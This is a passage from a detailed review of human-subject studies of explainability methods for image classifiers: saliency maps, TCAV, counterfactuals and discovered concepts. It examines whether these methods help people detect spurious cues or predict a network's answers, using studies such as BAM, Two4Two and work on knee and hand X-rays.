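Yang and Kim (2019) did this in *BIM*, a benchmark they later renamed BAM. Kim is the same Been Kim who worked on the caption experiment, and the paper describes that experiment's human evaluation as qualitative and lacking quantitative metrics. To provide such metrics, Yang and Kim made 100,000 pictures by pasting ten kinds of cut-out object, such as dogs, into ten kinds of scene, such as bamboo forests. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Each kind of object appeared equally often in each kind of scene, so the object could not help the second network name the scene.

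They then confirmed this with two checks. Removing the objects lowered the scene network's accuracy only from 94.0 to 93.6 per cent. When they kept the objects and replaced the scenes with grey, its accuracy fell to 9.8 per cent, which is what guessing would give. The caption paper reports only the first kind of check. The second would have exposed the imaginary network A, which labels every picture correctly from the caption alone.

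To turn a map into a score for an object, Yang and Kim averaged the map's values over the object's pixels:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i\in R}m_i$$

$R$ is the set of pixels that make up the object, and $m_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$. The contrast is the average score in the object network minus the average score in the scene network. A good method should show a large contrast, because the object matters to the object network and not to the scene network. For TCAV, the contrast is the difference between the two networks' TCAV scores.

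TCAV had the highest contrast, followed by GradCAM and then SmoothGrad. This ranking depends partly on the scale of each method's numbers, since halving every value in a map would halve its contrast without changing what the map shows.

Another of their tests is less exposed to that problem. They added dogs to between one and all ten of the scene classes and trained a network on each version. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97 to 78 per cent. When all ten classes had them, accuracy fell only from 95 to 93 per cent. Yang and Kim correlated each method's scores for the dog with these drops, a measure that does not depend on scale. TCAV again came first, with GradCAM close behind.

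So when a computer does the averaging, the best saliency method comes close to TCAV. The caption experiment did not include that saliency method, only Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Some of the workers' difficulty may therefore have come from those two methods, and some from having to add up brightness by eye. BAM does not show how much came from each, because no people took part in it. Yang and Kim do remark that it was hard to rank the methods by looking at the maps.

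BAM may also explain why workers judged the captions important. Yang and Kim generated patches that looked like a dog but hardly changed the network's output. In over 80 per cent of pictures, most of the methods, including Integrated Gradients, assigned much more importance to the region once the patch was added. GradCAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions. Yang and Kim point out that methods which multiply by the input are likely to respond to anything conspicuous in it. A printed word is conspicuous too, so the workers may have correctly read Integrated Gradients maps that wrongly highlighted captions the network did not need.

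The networks in BAM rely on a single region, which is the easy case for saliency methods. Joon Sik Kim and colleagues tested ten methods on their images of letters and boxes, and most did reasonably well on average when the network relied on one object. When it relied on a combination of objects, no method reached an overlap of 0.5 with the correct regions (1 would be a perfect match), and maps from networks with different rules looked alike. If a captioned network combined the word and the photograph in a similar way, its maps may not have contained the information participants needed to answer correctly.

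Attribution and named concepts can be used together. *Best of both worlds* (2021) combines Integrated Gradients with TCAV in one method that explains both single predictions and whole classes.

A fair test of which explanation communicates better would give one group TCAV scores, another the maps, a third the averages of the maps over the caption and the photograph, and a fourth only the photographs. The researchers would mark the answers against pictures in which the word and the object disagree. The 2018 experiment supports the narrower conclusion that these crowdworkers could not reliably tell which cue a network used from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad maps shown four at a time. The evidence is firmest for cabs in the network with 100 per cent noise, where the right answer is beyond dispute and workers still saw no difference between the photograph and a caption that had never been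 useful.

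## Deciding whether to deploy a model that relies on a spurious cue

The workers in the caption experiment rated how much a cue mattered to a network. A company or hospital usually faces the more practical question of whether to use the network at all. Participants in two later studies had to answer that question, and some in the second study worked from TCAV scores.

### Wrong labels and odd maps

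For the first study, reported in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) recruited 54 people through a university mailing list and asked them to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80 per cent had some experience of machine learning. Participants saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the network's label and a saliency map for each picture. The maps were plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Participants then rated whether the network was ready for customers, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

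Several of the networks had faults that anyone who knows dogs could see. The researchers had trained one on random labels and scrambled the last layer of another. *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models* (Adebayo, 2022) reports accuracies of 11.8 and 9.8 per cent for these two, about what guessing among ten breeds would achieve. Participants rejected both, and most cited the wrong breed names rather than the maps as their reason.

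Another network had a fault that testers could not see from its labels. Each breed in its training pictures had its own background, with beagles always in a canyon and pugs always on a highway. The network was right on 99.1 per cent of pictures with these backgrounds, while the normal network was right on 91.0 per cent of ordinary pictures, so a tester who looked only at the labels would have preferred the faulty network.

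Most participants reported that this network's maps highlighted parts of the picture they had not expected. Even so, their ratings varied widely, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that participants did not convincingly reject it. The averages depend a good deal on the kind of map:

| Map | Normal network | Network that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
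| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

The faulty network scored almost two points lower than the normal one with SmoothGrad, but slightly higher with Integrated Gradients. Different groups saw the same pictures with different maps, so the strange backgrounds cannot explain the difference between the two methods.

The study's headline finding is that people rely mainly on the labels, not the maps. This fairly describes the cases where the labels were wrong, though people didn't need a map in those cases. Where the labels were right, the maps clearly influenced people, but it is hard to tell how much because the study had no group that saw only pictures and labels. Adebayo and colleagues also warn that the finding may be specific to dogs. For example, someone who cannot read an X-ray cannot notice that its label is wrong.

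### Making a network depend on a tag

The second study, *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), focuses on spurious cues, especially ones nobody suspects. In its running example, an engineer receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray.

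The researchers used three sets of pictures: hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each set, they added a cue to the training pictures of one class. The cue was a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, every pre-puberty picture got the tag and no other picture did. The network could then learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones.

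To check whether it had, they computed a spurious score. They took pictures without the cue that the network did not assign to the linked class, added the cue, and counted how often the answer changed to that class. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer for picture $x$, $c$ is the cue and $j$ is the linked class, the score is

$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}=P\big(f(x\text{ with }c)=j \,\big|\, f(x)\neq j\big)$$

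Suppose the network assigns 1,000 untagged hand X-rays to the four age groups other than "pre-puberty". If adding a tag changes 900 of those predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. If it changes only 40, the score is 0.04. The researchers called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for one of the cues, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues and every class.

The caption experiment lacked this check, which puts the cue in conflict with the rest of the picture and records which one determines the network's prediction. A score above 0.85 is strong evidence of what the network relies on when the cue is present.

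The label "normal" is less certain. In the conference version of the paper, Adebayo and colleagues point out that a normal network may depend on spurious cues they did not plant. A participant who distrusts such a network may therefore be right.

### Do the explanations contain the answer?

Before involving participants, the researchers measured whether the explanations contained the information a person would need. They compared pairs of saliency maps using the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two images look. As a rule of thumb, they treated scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high.

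They made three comparisons, and a variant of the third. Some of them use an "ideal" map, which highlights the cue and nothing else. These are the values for SmoothGrad and the tag:

| Measure | Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-cue detection | Spurious network's map of a tagged picture, and the ideal map | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Cause for concern | Both networks' maps of an untagged picture | 0.39 | 0.41 |
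| False alarm | Both networks' maps of a tagged picture | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| False alarm, ideal version | Normal network's map of a tagged picture, and the ideal map | 0.53 | 0.73 |

A high value is good in the first row and bad in the other three. The maps highlight a tag that the network relies on (first row), but they also highlight a tag that it ignores (last row). For dogs, the two values are nearly the same, and with plain gradients the value is higher for the ignored tag (0.76) than for the one the network relies on (0.71). Someone who sees the tag highlighted on a photograph of a dog therefore learns very little about whether the network uses it.

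The blur was even harder to detect. With SmoothGrad, known-cue detection was only 0.20 for hand X-rays and 0.30 for dogs, so the maps mostly failed to show a cue that determined the answer.

The cause-for-concern measure represents the situation of an engineer who has only untagged pictures. If the maps from the spurious and normal networks look alike, she will have no warning. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag, yet by their own rule of thumb 0.39 and 0.41 indicate fairly weak similarity, so the two networks' maps looked rather different. The conclusion may still be right, because the engineer has one network and nothing to compare it with, and the maps from two normal networks might differ just as much. Adebayo and colleagues do not report a value for a pair of normal networks, which would have settled this.

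In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object to the measures themselves. On simple drawings of shapes, they found that heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for known-cue detection and 0.996 on the other two measures, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between two random images. The discrepancy probably comes from how each group scaled its maps, since the similarity index gives a high score to two very faint images. This discrepancy makes a value such as 0.66 hard to interpret by itself. Comparing two values for the same method and pictures, such as 0.76 and 0.73, is safer.

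The researchers used a statistical test to compare sets of TCAV concept scores. On the hand X-rays, the ordinary concepts were the finger joints, the wrist and the two forearm bones, which a radiologist would examine to judge age. When the analyst tested only these concepts, the scores of the spurious and normal networks did not differ significantly. Adding the cue as a concept revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. TCAV had one clear advantage over the maps, in that it did not falsely indicate that the normal network used the cue.

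Influence functions, the third kind of explanation, rank the training pictures by how much each one affects the network's error on a given test picture. A person may suspect from these rankings that the network relies on a tag, but only if they choose a tagged test picture and notice that the top-ranked training pictures all have tags too. A common quality measure for these rankings, the share of top-ranked pictures from the same class as the test picture, improved when the network relied on a spurious cue.

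### Two hundred recommendations

The researchers then recruited 200 participants and asked how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for deployment, again on a scale from 1 to 5. They told only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues. Participants judged normal and spurious networks using SmoothGrad maps, TCAV, influence functions or, as a control, only the network's predictions.

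The table gives the median ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, presumably a difference from the control.

| Explanation | Normal, uninformed | Normal, informed | Spurious, uninformed | Spurious, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influence functions | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Informed participants with TCAV were the only group whose median rating for the spurious network fell below the midpoint of the scale. Their median was 2, compared with 4 for informed participants without an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV was the only explanation that led people to reject the spurious network, and only when they knew about possible cues.

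All three kinds of explanation significantly changed uninformed participants' ratings of the spurious network, and the medians fell from 4 to 3. With influence functions, the drop probably reflected general caution, because the normal network's median fell by the same amount. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the normal network's median stayed at 4.

A useful explanation should make people rate the normal network above the spurious one, and a low rating for the spurious network is only half of that. Subtracting the medians gives a rough idea of how well each group told the two apart:

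| Explanation | Normal minus spurious, uninformed | Normal minus spurious, informed |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 1 |
| TCAV | 1 | 1 |
| Influence functions | 0 | 0 |
| None (control) | 0 | −1 |

SmoothGrad did as well as TCAV on this measure. Informed TCAV users rated both networks one point lower than informed SmoothGrad users did. Which method looks better depends on the company's rating cutoff. If it blocks a network only at a rating of 2 or below, TCAV is the only method with which the typical informed user would block the spurious network. If it releases a network only at 4 or above, the typical informed SmoothGrad user would correctly release only the normal network, while the typical informed TCAV user would release neither.

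The significance tests show a benefit of TCAV that the subtraction does not. Among informed participants, TCAV significantly lowered the rating of the spurious network, whereas SmoothGrad's only significant effect was to raise the rating of the normal one. Helping people catch a bad network is probably more useful to a hospital than reassuring them about a good one, since a faulty network can harm patients and a delay usually does less harm.

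Oddly, informed participants in the control group, who saw only predictions, preferred the spurious network, by a median of 4 to 3. Perhaps the cue made that network's labels more accurate on the pictures they saw, as the fixed backgrounds had done in 2020. The preference may also be due to chance, because one changed answer can move a median by a whole point. If 13 of 25 people answer 3 or more and 12 answer 2 or less, the median is 3, and one person switching from 3 to 2 lowers it to 2.

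### Missing details of the study

The reliability of the medians depends on how many people contributed to each one, which Adebayo and colleagues do not report. They describe a mixed design, in which each participant saw several conditions but not all of them. If the groups were equal in size, each median could come from 25, 50 or 100 people, depending on whether participants judged both networks, used all four displays, or did both.

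The main text refers readers to an appendix for recruitment and design, but the appendix only gives the participants' gender and experience and plots their ratings. It does not explain where the 200 people came from. Thirty called themselves machine-learning researchers, 21 practitioners and 50 very familiar with the field, which matches the paper's statement that about half had trained a model. Another 47 had limited familiarity and 52 had none. The introduction calls the participants "practitioners", which overstates the expertise of a group in which a quarter had no familiarity with machine learning.

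The paper's most important omission is what the TCAV group saw. For the dog networks, the researchers prepared concepts such as floppy ears, erect ears, head type and colour. The paper's charts for the hand X-rays include bars for the planted cues alongside the anatomical concepts. If participants saw a chart like that, the uninformed ones still gave the spurious network a 3 after seeing a bar for the cue, so their difficulty would have been recognising that the cue was a problem. If the uninformed group's chart left the cue out, they had almost no chance of finding it, and the two groups differed in what they saw as well as in what they knew. The published description fits both possibilities, which have quite different implications for TCAV.

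The researchers also don't state which spurious cue the network used, although in their introduction they credit TCAV with success only for visible cues. The cue matters because testing with a visible tag would be very different from testing with a blur.

Finally, a recommendation is only indirect evidence of what a participant has understood. One participant may refuse to deploy a network because of one wrong label, a confusing chart or a general distrust of AI. Another may find the cue and recommend the network anyway. In another study's pilot, people were willing to deploy a model they knew was biased. The paper reports only the ratings, although participants also gave reasons for them, and counting how many named the cue would have measured their understanding directly.

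### Known and unknown cues

Even if TCAV's success is real, the researchers had already done the hardest part of the work, because an analyst can find a tag with TCAV only by suspecting it and testing it against the right class. An analyst who thought only of ears, heads and colours would get a reasonable-looking chart for a network that relied on the tag "MGH".

Discovery methods such as ACE do not need a list of concepts from the analyst, but ACE does not reliably fill this gap because it can only find cues that it has first isolated as segments of the pictures. When the researchers ran this segmentation step on pictures with planted cues, it isolated the tag in only 25 per cent of the examples and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

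Saliency maps require less foresight than concept-based explanations because a map can highlight the tag without anyone naming it first. But an engineer still needs an X-ray that contains the tag and a map for the class linked to it. She may find such an X-ray by chance if she looks through enough of them. She then has to decide whether the highlight means the model relies on the tag, and false alarms make that difficult.

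Cardozo and colleagues are more optimistic about how much information the explanations contain. They trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks on simple pictures of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell spurious from normal networks using the explanations from 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the remaining 60 networks. The classifier's test accuracy is called the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would give 0.5.

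With Integrated Gradients maps, the classifier scored between 0.72 and 1.00, depending on the pictures and the cue. On one set of pictures, with a small square as the cue, it was right every time, even for pictures that had no square and belonged to classes never linked to it. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in such maps that would reveal the network's reliance on the cue. They conclude that explanations often contain information about spurious cues that people cannot perceive, but they did not test this on participants.

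The result is of little help to an engineer who doesn't know which spurious cue a model might rely on. The classifier learned from 140 networks, half of which the researchers already knew relied on the cue it later had to detect. An engineer would need to know the cue to assemble such a collection. The classifier may also have learned some other difference between the two groups of networks that would not help it judge a network from elsewhere.

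Concept-based explanations came last in most of these tests, scoring between 0.57 and 0.74, although a concept-based method had produced the only rejection among the 200 participants. The concept method was not TCAV, and it gave the classifier far fewer numbers to work with than a heatmap does. Having fewer numbers is a handicap for a classifier, but a person may find a few named scores easier to use than thousands of pixels.

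## Finding which features a model uses in a synthetic dataset

In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), some participants were willing to deploy a network they knew was biased. Martin Schüßler (the paper's Schuessler) writes in his dissertation, *User-Centred Evaluations in Computer Vision*, that some of them judged the network "good enough". Neither text gives numbers, so this is little more than an anecdote, but the participants' view is reasonable, because a network can be accurate enough to be useful even if it relies on something it should ignore.

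In their main study, Sixt and colleagues asked participants directly whether each of five attributes was relevant to the network. They needed to know the correct answer for all five to score the responses, so they used artificial images.

### Two animals made of blocks

The pictures come from Two4Two, a program that Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021) introduced a year earlier. It draws two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. Four blocks in a row form the spine, with a pair of legs at either end. One pair is always extended. The other sits towards the middle of the body in Peeky and outwards in Stretchy.

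People can learn this distinction in a few minutes, and nobody has prior beliefs about how a computer should recognise a Peeky. People do have such beliefs about objects in photographs, and in an earlier study some participants who were asked about a network's "horse" label began reasoning about riding equipment. Photographs with pasted-in objects, like those in Yang and Kim's BAM benchmark, have a different problem, because a dog in a bamboo forest looks so odd that participants would immediately suspect that the model uses the background.

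Two4Two lets researchers set each attribute separately. Sixt and colleagues set them as follows:

- **Legs:** The position is a number from 0 to 1. Peekies go up to 0.52 and Stretchies start at 0.48, so between these values the legs don't distinguish the animals.
- **Colour:** Animals range from red to blue. In the narrow band where the legs are no help, Stretchies tend to be red and Peekies blue. Further out, the colours even out.
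- **Block shape:** Clear Peekies consist mostly of cubes and clear Stretchies mostly of rounded blocks. In the ambiguous middle, shape has no link with the animal.
- **Background and posture:** Background colour, bending and rotation vary independently of the animal.

Colour therefore gives a network information that it can't get from the legs. Shape adds no information beyond what the legs provide, though a network may still learn to use shape as a redundant cue.

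### Which attributes the network used

A network may not use a pattern that appears in its training pictures, as the cabs in the caption experiment showed. Sixt and colleagues therefore changed one attribute of a picture at a time, kept everything else fixed, and compared the network's outputs. The network outputs a single score, called a logit. Its sign determines whether the network classifies the picture as Peeky or Stretchy, and its size reflects how certain the network is.

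They recorded how often the answer flipped and how far the score typically moved. They also fitted a straight line relating the change in the attribute to the change in the score. The fit gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in score changes that the line accounts for. $R^2$ would be 1 if making an animal bluer always moved the score towards Peeky in proportion. It would be 0 if a bluer background moved the score towards Peeky in one picture and equally far towards Stretchy in the next, even if those changes were large.

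| Attribute changed | Answers that flipped | Median change in score | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |
| Bending | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Turning left or right | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The figure for the legs is close to the maximum because a new random leg position produces the other animal only about half the time.

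The lower rows raise doubts about the answer key, which counts legs, colour and shape as relevant and the rest as irrelevant. Rotating the animal moved the score more than changing its block shape did, and flipped nearly as many of the system's answers. Sixt and colleagues justify the key on the grounds that shape, unlike rotation, pushes the score in a fairly consistent direction. That is a good reason not to call rotation a bias. But participants had to say how relevant an attribute was "for the system", and if a new background flips the system's answer for some picture, the background evidently mattered there.

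A straight line can also miss a regular effect. If the network scored the animal as more like Stretchy whenever it stood side-on, facing left or right, the line would miss this because the score would rise and fall twice in a full turn. An $R^2$ of zero for rotation therefore doesn't prove that the network responded to it randomly.

### A grid, altered pictures and highlighted regions

Each participant saw one of three displays, all for the same network and all with 50 pictures in ten rows of five.

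**The grid** gave no explanation beyond the network's outputs. It sorted pictures into five columns, from those the network was very certain were one animal, through unsure cases, to those it was very certain were the other. Participants could look for what the pictures in a column had in common. Anyone who can run a model can make such a grid, so a more elaborate explanation should work better than the grid to justify the extra effort. Sixt and colleagues point out that people already find biases by looking at a model's outputs. Twitter users, for example, looked at how the site's algorithm cropped their pictures and discovered that it favoured white people over people of colour.

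The researchers first checked that people using the grid missed some of the features, since otherwise no other display could have done better. In the 2021 paper, 30 people used a larger grid for a network with somewhat different biases; 83 per cent spotted the leg position, but only 43 per cent spotted the colour. Before the main study, Sixt and colleagues tested the new grid on 50 people and kept 43 of them. Of these, 86 per cent recognised that the legs mattered and 49 per cent recognised that colour did.

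**Counterfactuals** are altered versions of a picture that get a different output from the network. Each row showed one animal changing step by step from a confident Peeky to a confident Stretchy. To make these pictures, the researchers used an invertible neural network, which can turn its internal features back into a picture exactly. If $\varphi$ turns a picture $x$ into features $z=\varphi(x)$, the score is

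$$f(x)=w^{T}z+b$$

where $w$ is a list of weights and $b$ a constant. Moving the features along $w$ by a step $\alpha$ and running the network backwards gives the altered picture:

$$\tilde x=\varphi^{-1}(z+\alpha w)$$

The score changes by exactly $\alpha w^{T}w$. For example, if $w=(3,4)$, then $w^{T}w=25$, so a step of $\alpha=0.2$ raises the score by 5. The method uses no separate image generator, which could add changes of its own.

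The researchers factorised a layer's activations into ten **concepts** and kept the five that correlated best with the score. Each concept had two rows of pictures, one where it contributed positively and one where it contributed negatively. The relevant regions were highlighted, but the concepts were unnamed.

### Screening and preregistration

Sixt and colleagues preregistered the study by filing their hypotheses, sample size, statistical tests and exclusion rules before collecting any data. This prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. They predicted that counterfactuals would beat the grid. They expected concepts to do worse than the grid because highlighted regions cannot separate attributes in the same place.

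Participants were recruited through Prolific and had an academic degree and fluent English. They watched three videos, each under four minutes long, about the animals, machine learning and their assigned display. The examples in the videos had different biases from those in the study, so they did not reveal the answers. Participants took a multiple-choice test after each video, and anyone who failed a test twice was excluded. In the study, they had to justify each answer in writing and received a bonus of £0.40 for each correct one. They earned £11.45 an hour on average, including bonuses.

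The automatic rules removed 145 respondents, and the researchers replaced them until 240 people had finished, 80 per display. Two annotators then read the written justifications and excluded another 48 people who had copied and pasted answers or seriously misunderstood the task. The plan allowed for this step but left the annotators to judge what counted as a serious misunderstanding.

The exclusions were uneven, removing 9 people from the grid group, 18 from the counterfactual group and 21 from the concept group. A confusing display is likely to produce confused justifications, and removing the people who wrote them makes the display look better than it was. The annotators could also often have guessed which display a person had seen, since people wrote about rows and highlights.

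### What participants got right

The table shows the percentage of correct answers among the 192 people who remained.

| Attribute | Grid (71 people) | Counterfactuals (62) | Concepts (59) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 85.9 | 100.0 | 45.8 |
| Animal colour | 59.2 | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Block shape | 93.0 | 90.3 | 32.2 |
| Background | 95.8 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| Posture | 70.4 | 71.0 | 32.2 |
| All five | 80.8 | 84.5 | 32.2 |

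The counterfactual group's lead over the grid group was not significant ($p=0.44$), so the result did not support the prediction that counterfactuals would do better. A modest benefit remains possible. If we assume for illustration that individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, or one question in five, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +11 points.

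The lead also depends on the exclusions. If the excluded people in both groups had scored 50 per cent, including them would give averages of 76.7 per cent for counterfactuals and 77.3 per cent for the grid. The concept result depends much less on the exclusions. Even if all 21 people excluded from that group had answered every question correctly, including them would have raised its average to only 50 per cent.

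Counterfactuals helped people recognise that the legs and the colour were important, and made them worse at dismissing the background. These differences were significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but Sixt and colleagues had not preregistered the comparisons, so the results are better treated as hypotheses for another study to test.

The altered pictures caused the trouble with the background. The researchers trained a second network to estimate each attribute from a picture, and used it to measure how much the pictures changed. From one end of a row to the other, the legs changed by 0.66 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, the block shape by 0.62, the colour by 0.44 and the background by 0.045. Twenty-one participants mentioned noticing the change in the background, and 12 of them concluded that it was relevant. Those 12 had seen a real change and were wrong only about whether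 such a small one mattered. The pictures also changed more in shape than in colour, although the network being explained relied more on colour. Because the questions were yes-or-no, the researchers could not tell whether this misled anyone.

### Why the highlighted regions misled people

Guessing would have given the concept group 50 per cent, but participants could have done better without using the display. The tutorial had taught them that the legs distinguish the two animals, and answering "relevant" for the legs and "irrelevant" for everything else would have scored 60 per cent. Most of the concept group instead thought the legs were irrelevant, while 81 per cent thought the background was relevant and 68 per cent thought posture was.

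The doubtful answer key does not explain the concept group's lower score. If background and posture also counted as relevant, the group would score 52 per cent, still behind the grid at 54 per cent and counterfactuals at 65 per cent.

The written justifications give a better explanation. Many participants expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and every time. One reasoned that if leg position mattered, the highlights would cover only the legs and the nearby spine, but "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". The conclusion was sensible, but the display could not show what this participant was looking for. Another noted that some rows highlighted the animal but not the background, and could not tell whether the colour, the shape or the rotation was responsible. Highlighting could not distinguish between these features because all three belong to the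 same pixels.

The highlights were also coarse. They came from a layer that divides the picture into an 8-by-8 grid, so a highlight on the animal could easily extend into the background. This may be why so many people thought the background mattered.

Participants in all three groups, not only those shown concepts, tended to mistakenly expect a relevant attribute to hold in every picture. One grid user ruled out colour because there were blue animals of both kinds. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias, while those who looked for a tendency handled the exceptions better.

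### One concept method on one dataset

Each concept correlated only weakly with the network's score, at between 0.21 and 0.34, so none accounted for more than about 12 per cent of the variation in the score. Even someone who interpreted the concepts perfectly would have learned little from them.

This may partly result from how Sixt and colleagues adapted the method. In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (2020), Zhang, Madumal and colleagues factorised activations under the constraint that no value be negative. Sixt and colleagues dropped the constraint because the invertible network has negative activations. Zhang and colleagues had asked crowdworkers to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts, a task where guessing gives 20 per cent accuracy. Crowdworkers were right 63 to 81 per cent of the time with constrained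 concepts, depending on the network and pictures, and 38 to 57 per cent of the time with concepts from a standard factorisation that lacks the constraint. Zhang and colleagues also took their concepts from the last layer before the decision, where a concept's weight can be calculated exactly. Sixt and colleagues used a layer about halfway through the network, as a compromise between spatial detail and higher-level information.

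The result is therefore evidence against discovered concepts shown as regions without names, but it is little evidence about TCAV. Participants would probably have found a TCAV score for "blue" easier to use, but the questionnaire mentioned colour by name, so such a score would nearly have given them the answer. In a different experiment, another concept method did help people predict a model's answers.

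The study had no saliency-map group either. Sixt and colleagues designed the pictures to be hard for saliency maps. A map that highlights the animal's body would presumably leave people unable to tell colour from shape, as the concepts did, but the study didn't test this. A dataset built around overlapping attributes arguably puts any method that highlights regions at a disadvantage. The researchers reply that such overlaps are common in real pictures, for instance between race and gender in photographs of faces.

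The grid had the advantage of showing only two classes, with all five attributes visible in every picture. A grid cannot reveal a cue, such as a hospital tag, that is missing from its pictures. Participants also chose from a list of the five attributes, so they never had to think of colour or shape unprompted. Schüßler recommends example images "whenever possible" because they are easy to produce and have proved hard to outperform, but is unsure how well the grid would work with many classes.

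Sixt and colleagues published the dataset, the videos and the study so that others could test new explanations against the grid. Few seem to have done so. Schüßler's review of user studies up to 2023 lists no other group that used Two4Two. It counts one 2023 experiment as a partial replication because concepts gave people no advantage over example images. The task in that experiment was different, though, since people had to predict the network's answer. *FunnyBirds* (2023) also intervenes on artificial pictures, by removing parts of a bird such as its beak, but uses these interventions to score explanations by computer.

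More recent human studies have often used easier tasks. To test *DEXTER* (2025), a method that writes reports on a classifier's biases, researchers trained a network to judge age from pictures in which men were overrepresented in one age group and women in the other. They told participants about the bias before asking them to rate the reports, so participants didn't have to discover it themselves. *ConEx* (2026) still tests its concepts mainly by having people match highlighted regions, as Zhang and colleagues did six years earlier.

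## Predicting a model's answers after studying explanations

Sixt and colleagues had to build their own pictures to be able to grade their participants' answers. Tests of simulatability, in which people predict a network's answers, can also use ordinary photographs. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested six saliency methods this way in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*.

Each participant studied five pictures, along with the network's answers and, in most groups, a saliency map for each picture. The participant then predicted the network's answers for seven new pictures shown without maps. Everyone did this three times, for a total of 15 studied pictures and 21 predictions. While making predictions, participants could still look at the five pictures they had studied in that round.

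### Why the maps disappear during the test

A saliency map shown during the test can reveal the model's answer without explaining how the model reached it. For example, a method could simply put a bright dot in the left corner when the network answers "husky" and in the right corner when it answers "wolf". Participants who see the dot during the test can predict every answer correctly without knowing anything about how the network works. If the test pictures don't include the dot, having studied it doesn't help, and participants can do well only by learning something that applies to new pictures, such as "the network answers 'wolf' when there is snow".

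Colin and colleagues ran the test on three datasets, with eight groups for each. Six groups each studied one type of saliency map: plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the pixel values, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, or Occlusion, which slides a blank patch over the picture and records how much the score changes. A baseline group saw only the pictures and the network's answers.

The last group got placebo maps from a model of human visual attention, which marks the eye-catching parts of a picture without using the network. If people predict better only because a colourful display makes them look more closely, the placebo should help too.

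The researchers recruited 1,150 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They excluded anyone who failed a practice task, a quiz about the instructions, or a catch question in any of the three tests. Each catch question repeated a picture whose answer was still available. This left 723 people, or about 30 per group. The practice task and quiz came before the researchers split people into groups, so those exclusions could not bias the comparison between displays.

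### The utility score

To score a method, Colin and colleagues divide its group's accuracy in each session by the baseline group's accuracy in the same session, and combine the three ratios. Their published scores match a simple average:

$$\text{Utility}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\frac{a_s}{b_s}$$

Here $a_s$ is the accuracy of the group that studied the explanations and $b_s$ is that of the baseline group. For GradCAM on the pictures of huskies and wolves, the calculation goes as follows:

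| Session | GradCAM group | Baseline group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 2 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| 3 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |
| Average | | | 1.34 |

People who had studied GradCAM maps thus predicted about a third more answers correctly than people who had studied the same pictures without maps.

The highest possible score depends on how well the baseline group does. Perfect predictions would score 1.63 on the huskies and wolves, but only 1.33 on a dataset of leaves, where the baseline group was right about 75 per cent of the time. Even perfect predictions on the leaves would therefore score below GradCAM's 1.34, so scores from different datasets are not comparable.

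### Huskies, leaves and foxes

The first network had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Colin and colleagues chose pictures so that the network was wrong on half of them, which meant that a participant who ignored the network and named the animal would score 50 per cent. GradCAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad all led to significantly better predictions than the baseline.

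The second network sorted leaves from two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape, and it seemed to use the veins or the edges. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients significantly helped people predict its answers, although the plain gradient had been one of the two least useful methods on the huskies. Colin and colleagues suspect that the plain gradient's fine specks suit a small feature such as a vein, while GradCAM's coarse blobs suit a snowy background.

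The researchers did not balance the network's right and wrong answers in the leaf task, because they expected lay people to know no botany. But if the network was usually right, participants who learned from the maps how to tell the two families apart would also have predicted its answers well. Some of the gain may therefore reflect their learning to identify leaves rather than a better understanding of the network.

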